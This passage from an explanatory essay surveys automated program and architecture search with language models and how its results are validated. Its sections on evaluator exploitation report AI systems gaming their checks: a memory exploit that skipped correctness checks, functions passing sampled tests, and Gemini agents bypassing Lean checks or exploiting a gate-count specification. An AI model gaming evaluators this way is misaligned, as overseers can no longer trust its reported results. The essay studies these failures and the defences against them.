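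The 20% applies only to the problems Novikov and colleagues selected, all of which had to have an automatic score, and not to open problems in general. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to set them up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions.

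These results date from May 2025, and others have probably beaten some of the records since. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces an open system of the same kind, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that one group also used AlphaEvolve in theoretical work, to prove new limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

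### Open versions

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but others soon wrote similar systems. The programmer Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve in 2025, and the Japanese company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve the same year. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) presents DeepEvolve, which adds a step where a language model searches the research literature for ideas.

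CodeEvolve outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. This comparison is more informative than the one with AlphaEvolve, for which only published scores were available. But it doesn't establish a clear ranking, because CodeEvolve's developers ran the tests and their system did not beat both others on the remaining three problems. More specialised systems have followed, such as *CVEvolve* (2026), which develops algorithms for processing scientific data.

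### The commercial version

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025. The service opened to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026.

Customers run the evaluator on their own computers. AlphaEvolve sends them candidate programs, and the evaluator returns scores with short notes, such as a warning that a program has become slower on large inputs. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) describes this arrangement as important for companies that cannot share their code. The arrangement protects their test data better than their code, because Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* states that the service logs the full source code of every candidate.

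According to the reference, a search produces 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most, with up to 30 in progress at once, and can run for up to seven days. To reach the maximum in that time, each program would have to take no more than about three minutes on average to write and test. Google Cloud recommends keeping the code below 4,000 to 5,000 lines and using three to five scores when there are several goals.

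When programs are scored on several measures, there may be no single best one. Suppose one program is 95% accurate and takes 42 milliseconds, while another is 93% accurate and takes 30. Neither is better on both measures, so both belong to the Pareto frontier. A third program that is 92% accurate and takes 45 milliseconds does not, because the other two are both faster and more accurate. Users can set how often AlphaEvolve takes its parent programs from this frontier.

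The default language model has changed three times in 2026, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon, the default since 26 October. Two searches with the same code and settings may therefore have used different models to propose programs. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment has to specify the model.

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report results from customers. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its already optimised warehouse routes by a further 10.4%. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its demand forecasts by over 5% in 200 iterations. InfoQ points out that all such figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. The announcement also includes only successes, so readers can't tell from it how often AlphaEvolve fails to help.

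One reported success is doubtful as a discovery. A laboratory at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to model how death rates change with age, and says the system rediscovered a formula published in the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The laboratory may have left the formula out of its prompts, but the language model was trained on a vast amount of text that probably included it.

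Google DeepMind has since combined language models with stricter checking. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of Gemini 4 agents redesigned programs for quantum computers, with computer-checkable proofs of correctness. For a simulation related to nuclear fusion, the agents reduced the computation needed by a factor of 11.8 and the memory from 5,650 to 4,338 error-corrected qubits, the basic storage units of a quantum computer. They also made a widely used arcsine routine 290 times as fast.

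## What separates a program space from a fixed space

AlphaDev searches over programs, but within a fixed space. Its candidates are executable code, built only from instructions that people listed before the search began. Knowing that the candidates are code therefore isn't enough to tell what a search can reach.

Five other differences might separate the two kinds of space, though each has exceptions: whether new dimensions can appear, whether there is a useful measure of distance between candidates, how many candidates run, whether the result is a setting or a rule, and where prior knowledge enters.

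### New dimensions during the search

A program search can add choices that did not exist when it began. AlphaEvolve, for example, added 11 settings to its own hyperparameter sweep, whereas a search over the 14 settings of Karpathy's training script ends with values for those same 14.

Searching over programs does not require a language model. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole learning algorithms through random changes. Each candidate has three functions, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and update the memory after seeing the correct answer. Each line applies one of 65 operations typically learned by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The proposer randomly inserts, removes or alters a line, or rewrites a whole function.

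In one experiment, the search started from a simple neural network trained for only 10 passes through 800 examples. In all 30 runs, the search added code that lowers the learning rate during training, although nobody had listed a learning-rate schedule as an option. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 runs added such code.

The language still limits which programs the search can find. AutoML-Zero handles one training example at a time and has no loops, so it cannot express batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over many examples.

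The space called einspace is closer to a fixed list. Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *einspace*, define networks by a grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols until only operations remain. Its main rule is

$$M \to M\,M \;\mid\; B\,M\,A \;\mid\; P\,M\,R \;\mid\; C .$$

A module $M$ can become two modules in a row, a branch $B$ whose outputs are combined by $A$, a module between two operations that rearrange the data, or a single computation $C$, such as a linear layer. The space contains both convolutional networks and transformers, whereas the cells of DARTS are mostly convolutions. Modules can contain other modules, so there is no largest network. The sampler chooses $C$ with probability 0.32, just enough to keep the average number of new modules per module below one, so that sampling ends.

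A larger network involves more choices than a small one, so in a sense einspace gains new dimensions as networks grow, but it doesn't gain new operations. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026), Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues extended the grammar to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. During training, such a network must not see the items it has to predict, but many einspace networks mix information from all positions. Woehrle and colleagues rejected four simple fixes. Instead, they made the grammar track which values contain information about the future, and wrote checks for every operation. They also added five operations and removed three.

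All the networks the search found combined positions through a form of attention, often along with convolutions, because the grammar included no other way to do so. The researchers then added two ready-made recurrent operations, which carry a running memory along the sequence. On a copying task, the three reported networks reached 81% to 82% accuracy with the first grammar and over 99% with the larger one. On a harder version of the task, accuracy fell from about 98% to between 90% and 97%. Leaving out an operation can greatly reduce accuracy, but adding one does not help on every task, perhaps because it also makes the space harder to search.

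### Distances between candidates

Many methods for fixed spaces assume that similar candidates have similar scores. For programs, similar text is a poor guide to similar scores. In Karpathy's script, deleting one character changes a learning rate from 0.04 to 0.4 and may ruin the run, while renaming a variable throughout the file changes many characters and has no effect.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, treat two programs as neighbours if a language model wrote one from the other, instead of measuring a distance between them. On packing and routing problems, they found many separate peaks with similar scores. They also compared six language models on the travelling salesman problem, and the densest network of links between programs was about three times as dense as the sparsest. Which programs count as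 close therefore depends partly on the language model, whereas the distance between two learning rates is the same for every search method.

A rough distance for code can be learned. In *Towards Code-Oriented LM Embeddings for Surrogate-Assisted Neural Architecture Search*, Somu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) fed each network's code to a language model and recorded the model's internal activity as a list of numbers. They trained a second, small network to predict accuracy from those numbers. After training on 879 einspace networks, it ranked about 89% of pairs correctly (Kendall rank correlation 0.778).

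They also used these numbers in a Bayesian search of the table of 15,625 cells. The search came within 1% of the best CIFAR-100 accuracy after 132 evaluations, compared with 200 when it used the usual description of a cell. By 500 evaluations the two versions performed almost equally well. One fixed procedure had translated all the networks into code, so the code was more uniform than programs that a language model writes freely. The method may work less well on such programs.

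Grammars can cause this problem too, because einspace can derive the same network in several ways. AutoML-Zero detects duplicates by running each program on a few examples. If the predictions match those of an earlier program, it reuses that program's score, which made the search four times as fast. The lack of a ready-made distance between programs makes program search harder, but it isn't the defining feature of program search.

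### How many candidates run

Code can fail in ways that a list of settings rules out. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026), 212 (62%) of the 340 first programs from the language model Qwen3 were invalid. *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs* (2026) sorts 1,348 problem candidates from an architecture search by type of error. In 370 cases, the code did not match the inputs that the surrounding program expected, and in 192 it lacked a required function. These two types make up 42% of the total and are little evidence of whether the network designs were good.

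The failure rate depends on the set-up. *irace-evo* (2025), which adds code evolution to a tool for tuning algorithms, attributes compilation errors mainly to the prompt, the choice of language model and its sampling settings. A vague prompt makes the model more likely to depart from the intended structure.

Fixed spaces also contain candidates that fail. More than half of the random search trials on Karpathy's script ran out of memory. The einspace sampler avoids a different failure, mismatched data shapes, by tracking the shape at every step and backtracking when no rule fits.

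Yoshimura and colleagues' LLMasTool edits networks using parts of existing code, and gets much of this safety without a handwritten list of parts. An ordinary program, not a language model, extracts 1,422 modules and their adjustable settings from four public code libraries. Each network is a tree of modules. The search can change a setting, swap a module, insert or delete one, build a new module from existing ones, or repeat a type of edit that worked before. An algorithm chooses the general direction of each edit, and a language model fills in the details. Before training, the system checks that the network runs, stays within its size limits and contains the intended edit.

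Yoshimura and colleagues tested parts of the system with searches of 100 networks, each trained for one epoch. The starting network had 24.21% accuracy. Letting the language model rewrite the code raised this to 28.62%, and tree edits raised it to 33.44%. The full system reached 40.78%, but only 33.21% with basic modules instead of the extracted ones. The language model had 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about how well a leading model would rewrite code.

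Good programs can be rare even when most programs run. Nearly every AutoML-Zero program should run, because each operation reads memory of the right type and all memory starts at zero. When Real and colleagues looked for programs that learn a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in $10^7$ beat a hand-designed one, even though they had limited the search to the necessary operations and the right number of lines. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in $10^{12}$. At 10,000 programs per second, one processor core would need about 50 minutes for a 95% chance of finding a good program in the first case and over nine years in the second.

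### A setting or a rule

A tuned learning rate is a single value, while a program can compute a different answer for each new input, as one does in Google's data centres.

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors (CPUs) are free, no further job can use them. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to rewrite the function that rates machines for a job. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free CPUs that the job needs, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The function that AlphaEvolve found is

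$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives.

Take a job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory:

| Free on the machine | $c$ | $m$ | Score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 CPUs, 4 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 5 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 6 CPUs, 1 GB |

Borg would choose the first machine. On the second, the job would leave six CPUs but only 1 GB of memory, too little for most jobs. The formula produces this preference because its two ratios add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and to more when the shares differ.

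If someone had already written down the four terms, a Bayesian optimiser could have tuned their weights. (AlphaEvolve left all four at 1, so tuning might still improve them.) But if the given formula had been only $-(a c + b m)$, no choice of $a$ and $b$ would have ranked machines as AlphaEvolve's function does. That function scores shares of 0.25 and 0.25 above shares of 0.5 and 0.5, so $a + b$ would have to be positive. It also scores 0.5 and 0.5 above both 0.1 and 0.8 and 0.8 and 0.1. These last two pairs average 0.45 and 0.45, so with $a + b$ positive, the simpler formula must score at least one of them above 0.5 and 0.5. The program search chose the form of the formula, including the ratios, which tuning could not have added.

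During the search, Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator using past workloads. They then tested the best candidate on recent workloads not used in the search, and it outperformed the function already in use. After Google introduced it across its data centres, measurements showed that it recovered otherwise unused capacity averaging 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

A rule can also replace repeated searches. Google splits large matrices into blocks to multiply them on its chips. An ordinary search for good block sizes has to start again whenever the shape of the matrices changes, so Novikov and colleagues evolved a function that computes block sizes from the shape.

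But fixed spaces can also produce rules that work on new inputs, such as tuned formulas and trained neural networks. Novikov and colleagues chose the evolved function over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand and debug. And a program search can return a single object, such as AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres.

AutoML-Zero suggests that the evaluator matters more here than the type of space. Real and colleagues generated data with small neural networks and searched for programs that could predict it. When they scored candidates on data from one network, the search found a program with that network's weights written into it. When they used up to 100 networks with different weights, memorising no longer worked, and the search found a program that learns the weights by backpropagation, the standard method of tracing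 an error back through the layers.

### Where prior knowledge enters

Designers of a fixed space put much of their knowledge into the list of options. Ericsson and colleagues compared searches on eight tasks, ranging from images and language to chess. Random search averaged 80.41% accuracy in the DARTS space and 59.76% in einspace. The DARTS result comes from an earlier paper, so the training may have differed, but the gap is large. The DARTS designers had already excluded most bad networks, along with most unusual ones.

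A good starting point can supply some of the missing knowledge. In einspace, regularised evolution from random networks averaged 63.70%, only four points above random search. A standard ResNet scored 72.55% without any search, and evolution starting from it reached 78.17% in half as many steps. Most of the improvement over random search therefore came from the human-designed ResNet.

Program search has the same sources of knowledge and, if the proposer is a language model, everything the model learned in training. A language model was trained on many descriptions of backpropagation, so if it writes the method down, it is recalling it rather than discovering it. AutoML-Zero's random edits had no such source, although Real and colleagues had limited the operations to those that a two-layer network needs. In a later experiment, they allowed many more operations and started from empty programs.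 The best resulting program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network designed by hand.

Jeong and colleagues measured separately what a language model's knowledge and a conventional search contribute. For each of 17 tasks, a language model proposed networks and received their results. Its best designs beat the best published results on 10 tasks. The model then turned each design into a fixed space of up to 20 slots, with up to eight options for each, and regularised evolution searched that space. This second search reduced the error from 45.08% to 38.71% on one classification task and from 3.54% to 3.53% on another, and it brought no improvement on two tasks. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little. The language model's proposals tended to improve quickly and then level off, which left room for the second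 search.

### The finite-space objection

One could object that programs of limited length are also a fixed space. There are $256^{4000}$ possible files of 4,000 bytes, or about $10^{9633}$, and we can describe them in advance as a space with 4,000 dimensions and 256 options in each. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) also supports the objection. It treats everything that a grammar can generate as a search space, and shows that DARTS and other well-known spaces fit this form. Programming languages have grammars too, so the programs in a language can be treated as a search space in the same way.

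The objection is formally correct. Size doesn't separate the two kinds of space either, since einspace is infinite and the set of 4,000-byte files is finite. But any search tries only a tiny part of such a space, so in practice it matters which candidates the proposer is likely to produce. If it produces a certain program with probability $q$, it needs $1/q$ proposals on average to find that program. For random bytes, $q$ is too small to be practical for almost any useful program. A language model can make it far larger, as when FunSearch found full 15-dimensional sets that random edits never reached.

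The other practical difference is the cost of adding a dimension. To add a setting to a hyperparameter search, someone has to write the code that uses it and choose a range, and the earlier trials contain no information about its effect. In the other spaces, the work falls in different places:

| Space | What a search can combine | How a new operation gets in |
|---|---|---|
| einspace | listed operations, in networks of any size | people extend the grammar |
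| LLMasTool | 1,422 extracted modules | a program extracts modules from more code |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 basic operations | random edits build it from simpler ones |
| AlphaEvolve | any code in the marked sections | a language model writes it |

By this test, einspace is a fixed space, even though it is infinite. LLMasTool is also fixed during a run, though it is much easier to extend. AutoML-Zero is a program space because adding a new kind of step takes no more effort than any other trial, but useful edits of this kind are very rare. In AlphaEvolve, they are common enough to find within thousands of proposals. The boundary is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what proposes the edits. For example, a program search would become hyperparameter tuning if its language model only ever changed the learning rate.

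This also affects what we can conclude from a failed search. Ullrich and Hack could prove that no shorter program sorts four numbers because their fixed set of instructions allowed an exhaustive search. After a failed code-evolution run, a different language model might still generate a better program on the first try.

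## How a result is shown to be valid

A candidate can score well because it is good, because of luck, or because the evaluator has a flaw. A validity check is a test or proof, separate from the score, that a candidate does what it should. Such a check can be conclusive for many programs, but usually not for a learning rate or a network layout, because the claim there is that one candidate performs better than others, and people can only estimate performance by measuring it.

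### Tests that amount to a proof

Testing normally shows only that a program works on the inputs it was tested on. AlphaDev's short sorting routines are an exception, because their instructions only copy and compare values. For example, the inputs (5, 2, 9) and (40, 10, 70) have the same order pattern, with the smallest number second and the largest third. The program's first comparison has the same outcome for both, so the program makes the same moves, and its registers hold corresponding numbers when it reaches the next comparison. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the program rearranges both inputs in the same way and must sort both if it sorts either.

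One test for each pattern is therefore enough. Three numbers have 13 patterns: six in which all the numbers differ, six in which exactly two are equal, and one in which all three are equal. The patterns with ties are necessary because a program might fill a register with two conditional moves, one that acts when A is smaller than B and one that acts when A is larger. If A equals B, neither acts, and the register keeps its old value.

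The argument also works for lists of varying length, provided the program compares the length only with constants and the elements only with each other. Lists of one to five elements have 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541 patterns, so 633 tests would cover VarSort5.

There is weaker evidence that AlphaDev's routine for decoding VarInt, a number format used in Protocol Buffers, is correct. Mankowitz and colleagues checked it on 80 inputs. VarInt splits a number into groups of seven bits and stores each group in its own byte, with an eighth bit to show whether another byte follows. The decoder has to shift and combine these bits, so its behaviour depends on the numbers' values, not only their order. A 32-bit number has over four billion possible values. Eighty well-chosen tests can cover every encoded length and will catch most mistakes, but they don't prove that the routine is correct.

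### Results that anyone can check

Some searches return a certificate, an object that anyone can check without trusting the program that found it. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices is a list of constants. If we number the 16 entries of each matrix, the method is correct when

$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} U_r[i]\, V_r[j]\, W_r[k] = T_{ijk} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k,$$

where $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if ordinary multiplication adds the product of entry $i$ of $A$ and entry $j$ of $B$ to entry $k$ of the result, and 0 otherwise. This gives $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations. Because the evaluator rounds the constants, a computer can check every equation exactly. If all of them hold, the method works for every pair of matrices.

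A matrix multiplication formula must be exact to count as a valid result, because a nearly correct one does not show that an exact one with the same number of multiplications exists. For some matrix products, known formulas approximate the answer as closely as desired with fewer multiplications than any exact method needs.

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions needed a further step because the search used ordinary decimal arithmetic and reduced a penalty for overlaps, which may never reach exactly zero. Novikov and colleagues published the result as 593 points with whole-number coordinates, in which every two points are farther apart than any point is from the centre. In a triangle formed by the centre and any two points, the side between the points is therefore the longest, so the angle at the centre is the largest and is at least 60 degrees. Spheres that touch the central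 one in those two directions therefore don't overlap. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs in whole-number arithmetic.

The score that guides a search can differ from the check that validates its result, as in the sphere problem. There, a smooth penalty makes it easier for the search to improve, while an exact check determines whether the result is valid. This check proves only that 593 spheres fit. The best upper bound listed in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* is 868, so an arrangement with many more spheres may exist.

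A certificate covers only one object, so a claim about infinitely many cases needs a general proof. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that AlphaEvolve does not provide such a proof. It explores constructions that a computer can check, and mathematicians then have to prove that a pattern found on a finite test set holds in general.

In the work on Kakeya sets, other AI systems did part of that step. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set small. The sets here are in a finite space whose size depends on a prime number $p$. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such sets for many primes. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, then derived formulas for their sizes, and the mathematicians compared these with the actual sizes for several primes. For one three-dimensional construction, the theorem-proving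 system AlphaProof turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, because it was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the data.

### Random tests and expert review

AlphaEvolve also rewrote low-level code for FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, and made it 32% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original code's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

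The review was necessary because random tests are poor at finding rare errors. If a program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss the problem 99.9% of the time. Reviewing every candidate would take far too long, but experts only have to review the winning program. Review becomes harder as programs grow, and its reliability depends on how careful the reviewers are.

Random tests may be enough for tasks that tolerate rare errors. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, point out that a quantum circuit can sometimes leave out parts needed only for unusual inputs, as long as the chance of failure stays under control. If a finished program passes all of 3,000 fresh tests drawn at random from the inputs it will face, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

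Chip design has stricter checks. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's machine-learning chips, and the rewrite had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly before it was included in an upcoming chip (Google DeepMind, 2025). Such verification does not measure how much a change matters, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tools used later in the design process independently found the same simplification.

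### Machine-checked proof

Large quantum programs are almost impossible to test. Describing a general state of 50 qubits takes about $10^{15}$ numbers, and useful programs need thousands of qubits, more than ordinary computers can simulate or today's quantum computers can run reliably. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a proof with every program.

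Researchers first write a specification in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a small, trusted program can check line by line. The specification states what the quantum program must do and leaves blanks for the program, the resources it uses, and proofs that both are correct. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then fill in the blanks.

The agents can edit files in their own workspace, so they could make the task easier by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption. To prevent this, a separate verifier reruns each submission in a clean environment. It accepts the submission only if the theorems and all the definitions they depend on match a frozen copy of the specification, the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and the proved cost matches the claimed cost.

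Besides the fusion simulation, the agents reduced the resources needed by a factor of 8.22 for simulating a light-driven chemical reaction and 2.49 for calculating energy levels in an enzyme that breaks down medicines. Resources here are measured as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, an operation that is resource-intensive on error-corrected machines.

Nearly all of the 290-fold improvement in the arcsine routine came from the stage that used ordinary tests. In that stage, the agents used only a restricted kind of circuit that ordinary computers can simulate, so each check took seconds. This reduced the routine's resource use from more than 108 million to 415,000, a factor of about 260. Researchers then lifted the restriction, and with formal proofs the agents reduced resource use by another 11%, to 370,000. Formal proof was essential for the three scientific simulations.

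A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. For consistency with earlier work, the specification for the chemical reaction required correct results for all input states, including physically impossible ones. This may rule out programs that need fewer resources and would work just as well in practice. Shirobokov and colleagues also prove resource requirements for an idealised machine, and their programs for the scientific simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will have.

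Machine-checked proof works for ordinary software too. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), Kohli and Chaudhuri describe agents that wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. Nobody could review a proof of that length by hand, but Lean checks the proof, so people only have to review the statements being proved.

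### When the best score is partly luck

No such proof is available for the claim that a learning rate of 0.03 trains a better model than 0.04. Hyperparameter and architecture searches have to compare measured scores, which vary with the random starting point of training and the choice of validation data.

Suppose that 100 candidates are equally good, and that random error shifts each score by a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.002$ bits per byte. The search reports the best score, which is probably one of the luckiest. If the errors $z_i$, measured in standard deviations, follow a normal distribution, the best candidate will on average look better than it is by

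$$\sigma \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1, \dots, z_{n})\big].$$

| Candidates tried | Expected maximum of $z$ | Apparent gain (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0031 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0065 |

With 100 candidates, the search appears to gain 0.005 when it has gained nothing. For comparison, TPE improved Karpathy's script by about 0.014 on average.

When candidates really differ, luck explains less of the winner's lead. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

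$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} .$$

When $\tau$ falls from 0.004 to 0.001, the share of the lead that is real drops from 80% to 20%. This share therefore tends to shrink late in a search, when most candidates are already good and differ little.

One remedy is to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Averaging four runs halves the error from the seeds, but doing this for every candidate takes four times as much compute. Running the search once and then repeating only the ten best candidates takes less. Their original scores are inflated, so the comparison should use only the new runs. Even then, if the ten candidates were equally good, the highest four-run average would overstate the winner's quality by about 0.0015. The published figure should therefore come from a further set of runs for the winner alone.

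Repeated runs don't remove the error that comes from the validation data, because every run uses the same text. Held-out data reveals that error, but only if nobody uses it to make choices. A team that tests ten finished searches on the held-out data and publishes the best has used it as part of the search. Neither repeated runs nor held-out data helps when short training runs rank candidates differently from full ones.

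Program searches have the same problem whenever their scores are measurements. Thirteen tests can prove that a routine sorts three numbers correctly, but its speed has to be measured. For their final results, Mankowitz and colleagues measured speed on 100 machines and calculated 95% confidence intervals. The interval was 235,898 to 236,887 time units for AlphaDev's VarSort3 and 245,331 to 246,470 for the human benchmark. These intervals are far apart, so measurement noise is very unlikely to explain the 4% difference.

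Programs can also fit their test cases too closely. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues used OpenEvolve to write rules for running jobs on discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Rules evolved on a single pattern of machine availability did worse on other workloads. The instructions and tools around a language-model agent can overfit in the same way.

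### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

Evaluator exploitation means a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator rather than by solving the problem. Repeating the test usually won't expose it, because the candidate will score just as well. The search will also choose that candidate as a parent and may refine the exploit.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite code for graphics processors. The company reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Users soon found that some of these gains were not real, and one user measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. More generally, memory in such tests can still hold the right answer from the reference program, and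 a candidate can appear very fast by returning that answer without computing anything.

Other exploits don't interfere with the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited evaluators that checked a condition only at certain points. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function $\cos(200\pi x)$ passes because it equals 1 at each of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up.

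The first problem that the mathematicians tried had this kind of flaw. The goal was to find a function of fixed total area whose smallest overlap with copies of itself, shifted by up to one unit, is as large as possible. The evaluator estimated the overlaps numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that scored impossibly high. The mathematicians write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. The evaluator could then also be exact. As the shift grows, the overlap of such a function with its copy changes linearly between multiples of the step width, so its lowest value must occur at one of those multiples, where a computer can calculate it as a finite sum.

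Cheng and colleagues saw a cruder trick when they evolved code to detect failures in groups of cooperating AI agents. Some candidate programs skipped one stage of the evaluation and scored highly without doing the whole task.

In the quantum project in 2026, for example, some candidates bypassed the Lean checks in the agents' own workspace, and the external verifier and criticism from other agents filtered these out. Others exploited how a specification counted Toffoli gates, a common operation in quantum circuits, to improve their official score without improving the circuit. A proof checker can't catch this, since the theorem may be true and its proof correct. The fault was in the specification, which had to be revised by hand. Formal proof therefore moves the weak point from the tests to the specification, which is at least much shorter and easier to review.

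### Better evaluators and what they miss

Cheng and colleagues recommend testing on varied workloads that include unusual cases, combining several measures such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding adversarial tests for shortcuts. A program that takes a shortcut then has to pass several checks to be accepted. But people can write adversarial tests only for shortcuts they have thought of, and a search that tries thousands of programs may find others.

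Running candidates in isolation prevents tampering, because the evaluator can keep the correct answers, the timer and the scoring code where a candidate can't access them. This would stop a program from copying the reference answer, but it would not catch the cosine function, which passes a faulty test without altering it.

Implausible scores are a useful warning of an exploit. In the overlap problem, mathematicians already had a proved limit, so they could tell the scores were impossible. Many engineering problems have no such limit, and even where one exists, an exploit that improves the score by 3% may look like ordinary progress.

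An evaluator can also be too simple, even if it contains no outright error. Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve to find a better order for database transactions, with a simulator that assumes every operation takes one unit of time. When the whole batch was available in advance, the evolved method finished in 34% less time than a leading method designed for a more restricted setting. Operations in a real database take different amounts of time, so the real saving could be quite different. Cheng and colleagues advise testing candidates with quick estimates first, then moving the promising ones to more detailed simulators and finally to the real system. They also note that the detail a simulator needs depends on which solutions the search might try. A simulator that predicts the performance of familiar methods well may still be wrong about a new one.

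### Whether a fixed space is safer

A fixed space prevents the kind of tampering that Sakana AI's system discovered, because a list of settings can't overwrite a timer or copy the answer from memory. AlphaEvolve's marked sections give weaker protection. They keep the search from editing the scoring code, but a candidate still runs as a program, and without isolation it may be able to interfere with the evaluator.

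A search over a fixed space can improve the score without improving the method, even if none of the settings changes the scoring code. If the random seed is one of the settings, the search will pick a lucky seed. If the amount of validation text is a setting, the search may choose an amount for which the text happens to be easy. Selection on noisy scores affects both fixed spaces and program spaces.

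Some fixed spaces guarantee correct results. Gu and colleagues explain that automatic optimisers for quantum circuits usually make only predefined changes that preserve the circuit's function. If the starting circuit is correct, every candidate is too, and only its efficiency needs measuring. Database software can likewise reorder the joins in a query without changing its results, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite preserves them.

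This safety limits what the search can find. Gu and colleagues let language models propose whole circuits and used an independent evaluator to verify and score them. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude received plain-language specifications for eight circuits and worked largely on its own. In seven of the tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known ones. In the eighth, which involves division in modular arithmetic, Claude found a new design that made practical use of an algorithm previously considered unsuitable for quantum circuits. Optimisers that only make small safe changes to an existing circuit are unlikely to find such a design. But when a model can redesign the whole circuit, correctness depends entirely on the evaluator.

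## Searching over whole training pipelines

A search can speed up part of the training computation, which produces the same model sooner, or change the training method, which produces a different model. An evaluator can check a faster component by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, comparing their outputs and timing them, often within seconds, but it has to train a model to check a new training method.

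### A faster kernel for Gemini

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. One of the kernels that Google uses to train its Gemini models multiplies large matrices. These don't fit into the fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic units, so the kernel splits them into blocks, called tiles. If both matrices are $n \times n$ and the tiles are squares of side $b$, the kernel loads about

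$$\frac{2n^3}{b}$$

numbers from slower memory. For $n = 4{,}096$, this is about 1.07 billion numbers with tiles of side 128, and half as many with tiles of side 256. But doubling the side also quadruples the fast memory that each tile takes up. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the memory that neighbouring operations need and the details of the compiler, so a good general rule is hard to write.

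AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing a kernel's tile sizes. Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users were working with. They used half of these to guide the search, which timed each candidate rule on real chips, and the other half to test whether the final rule worked on new shapes. A bad rule could slow the kernel down but could not change its result, because tile sizes only affect how the kernel divides up the work.

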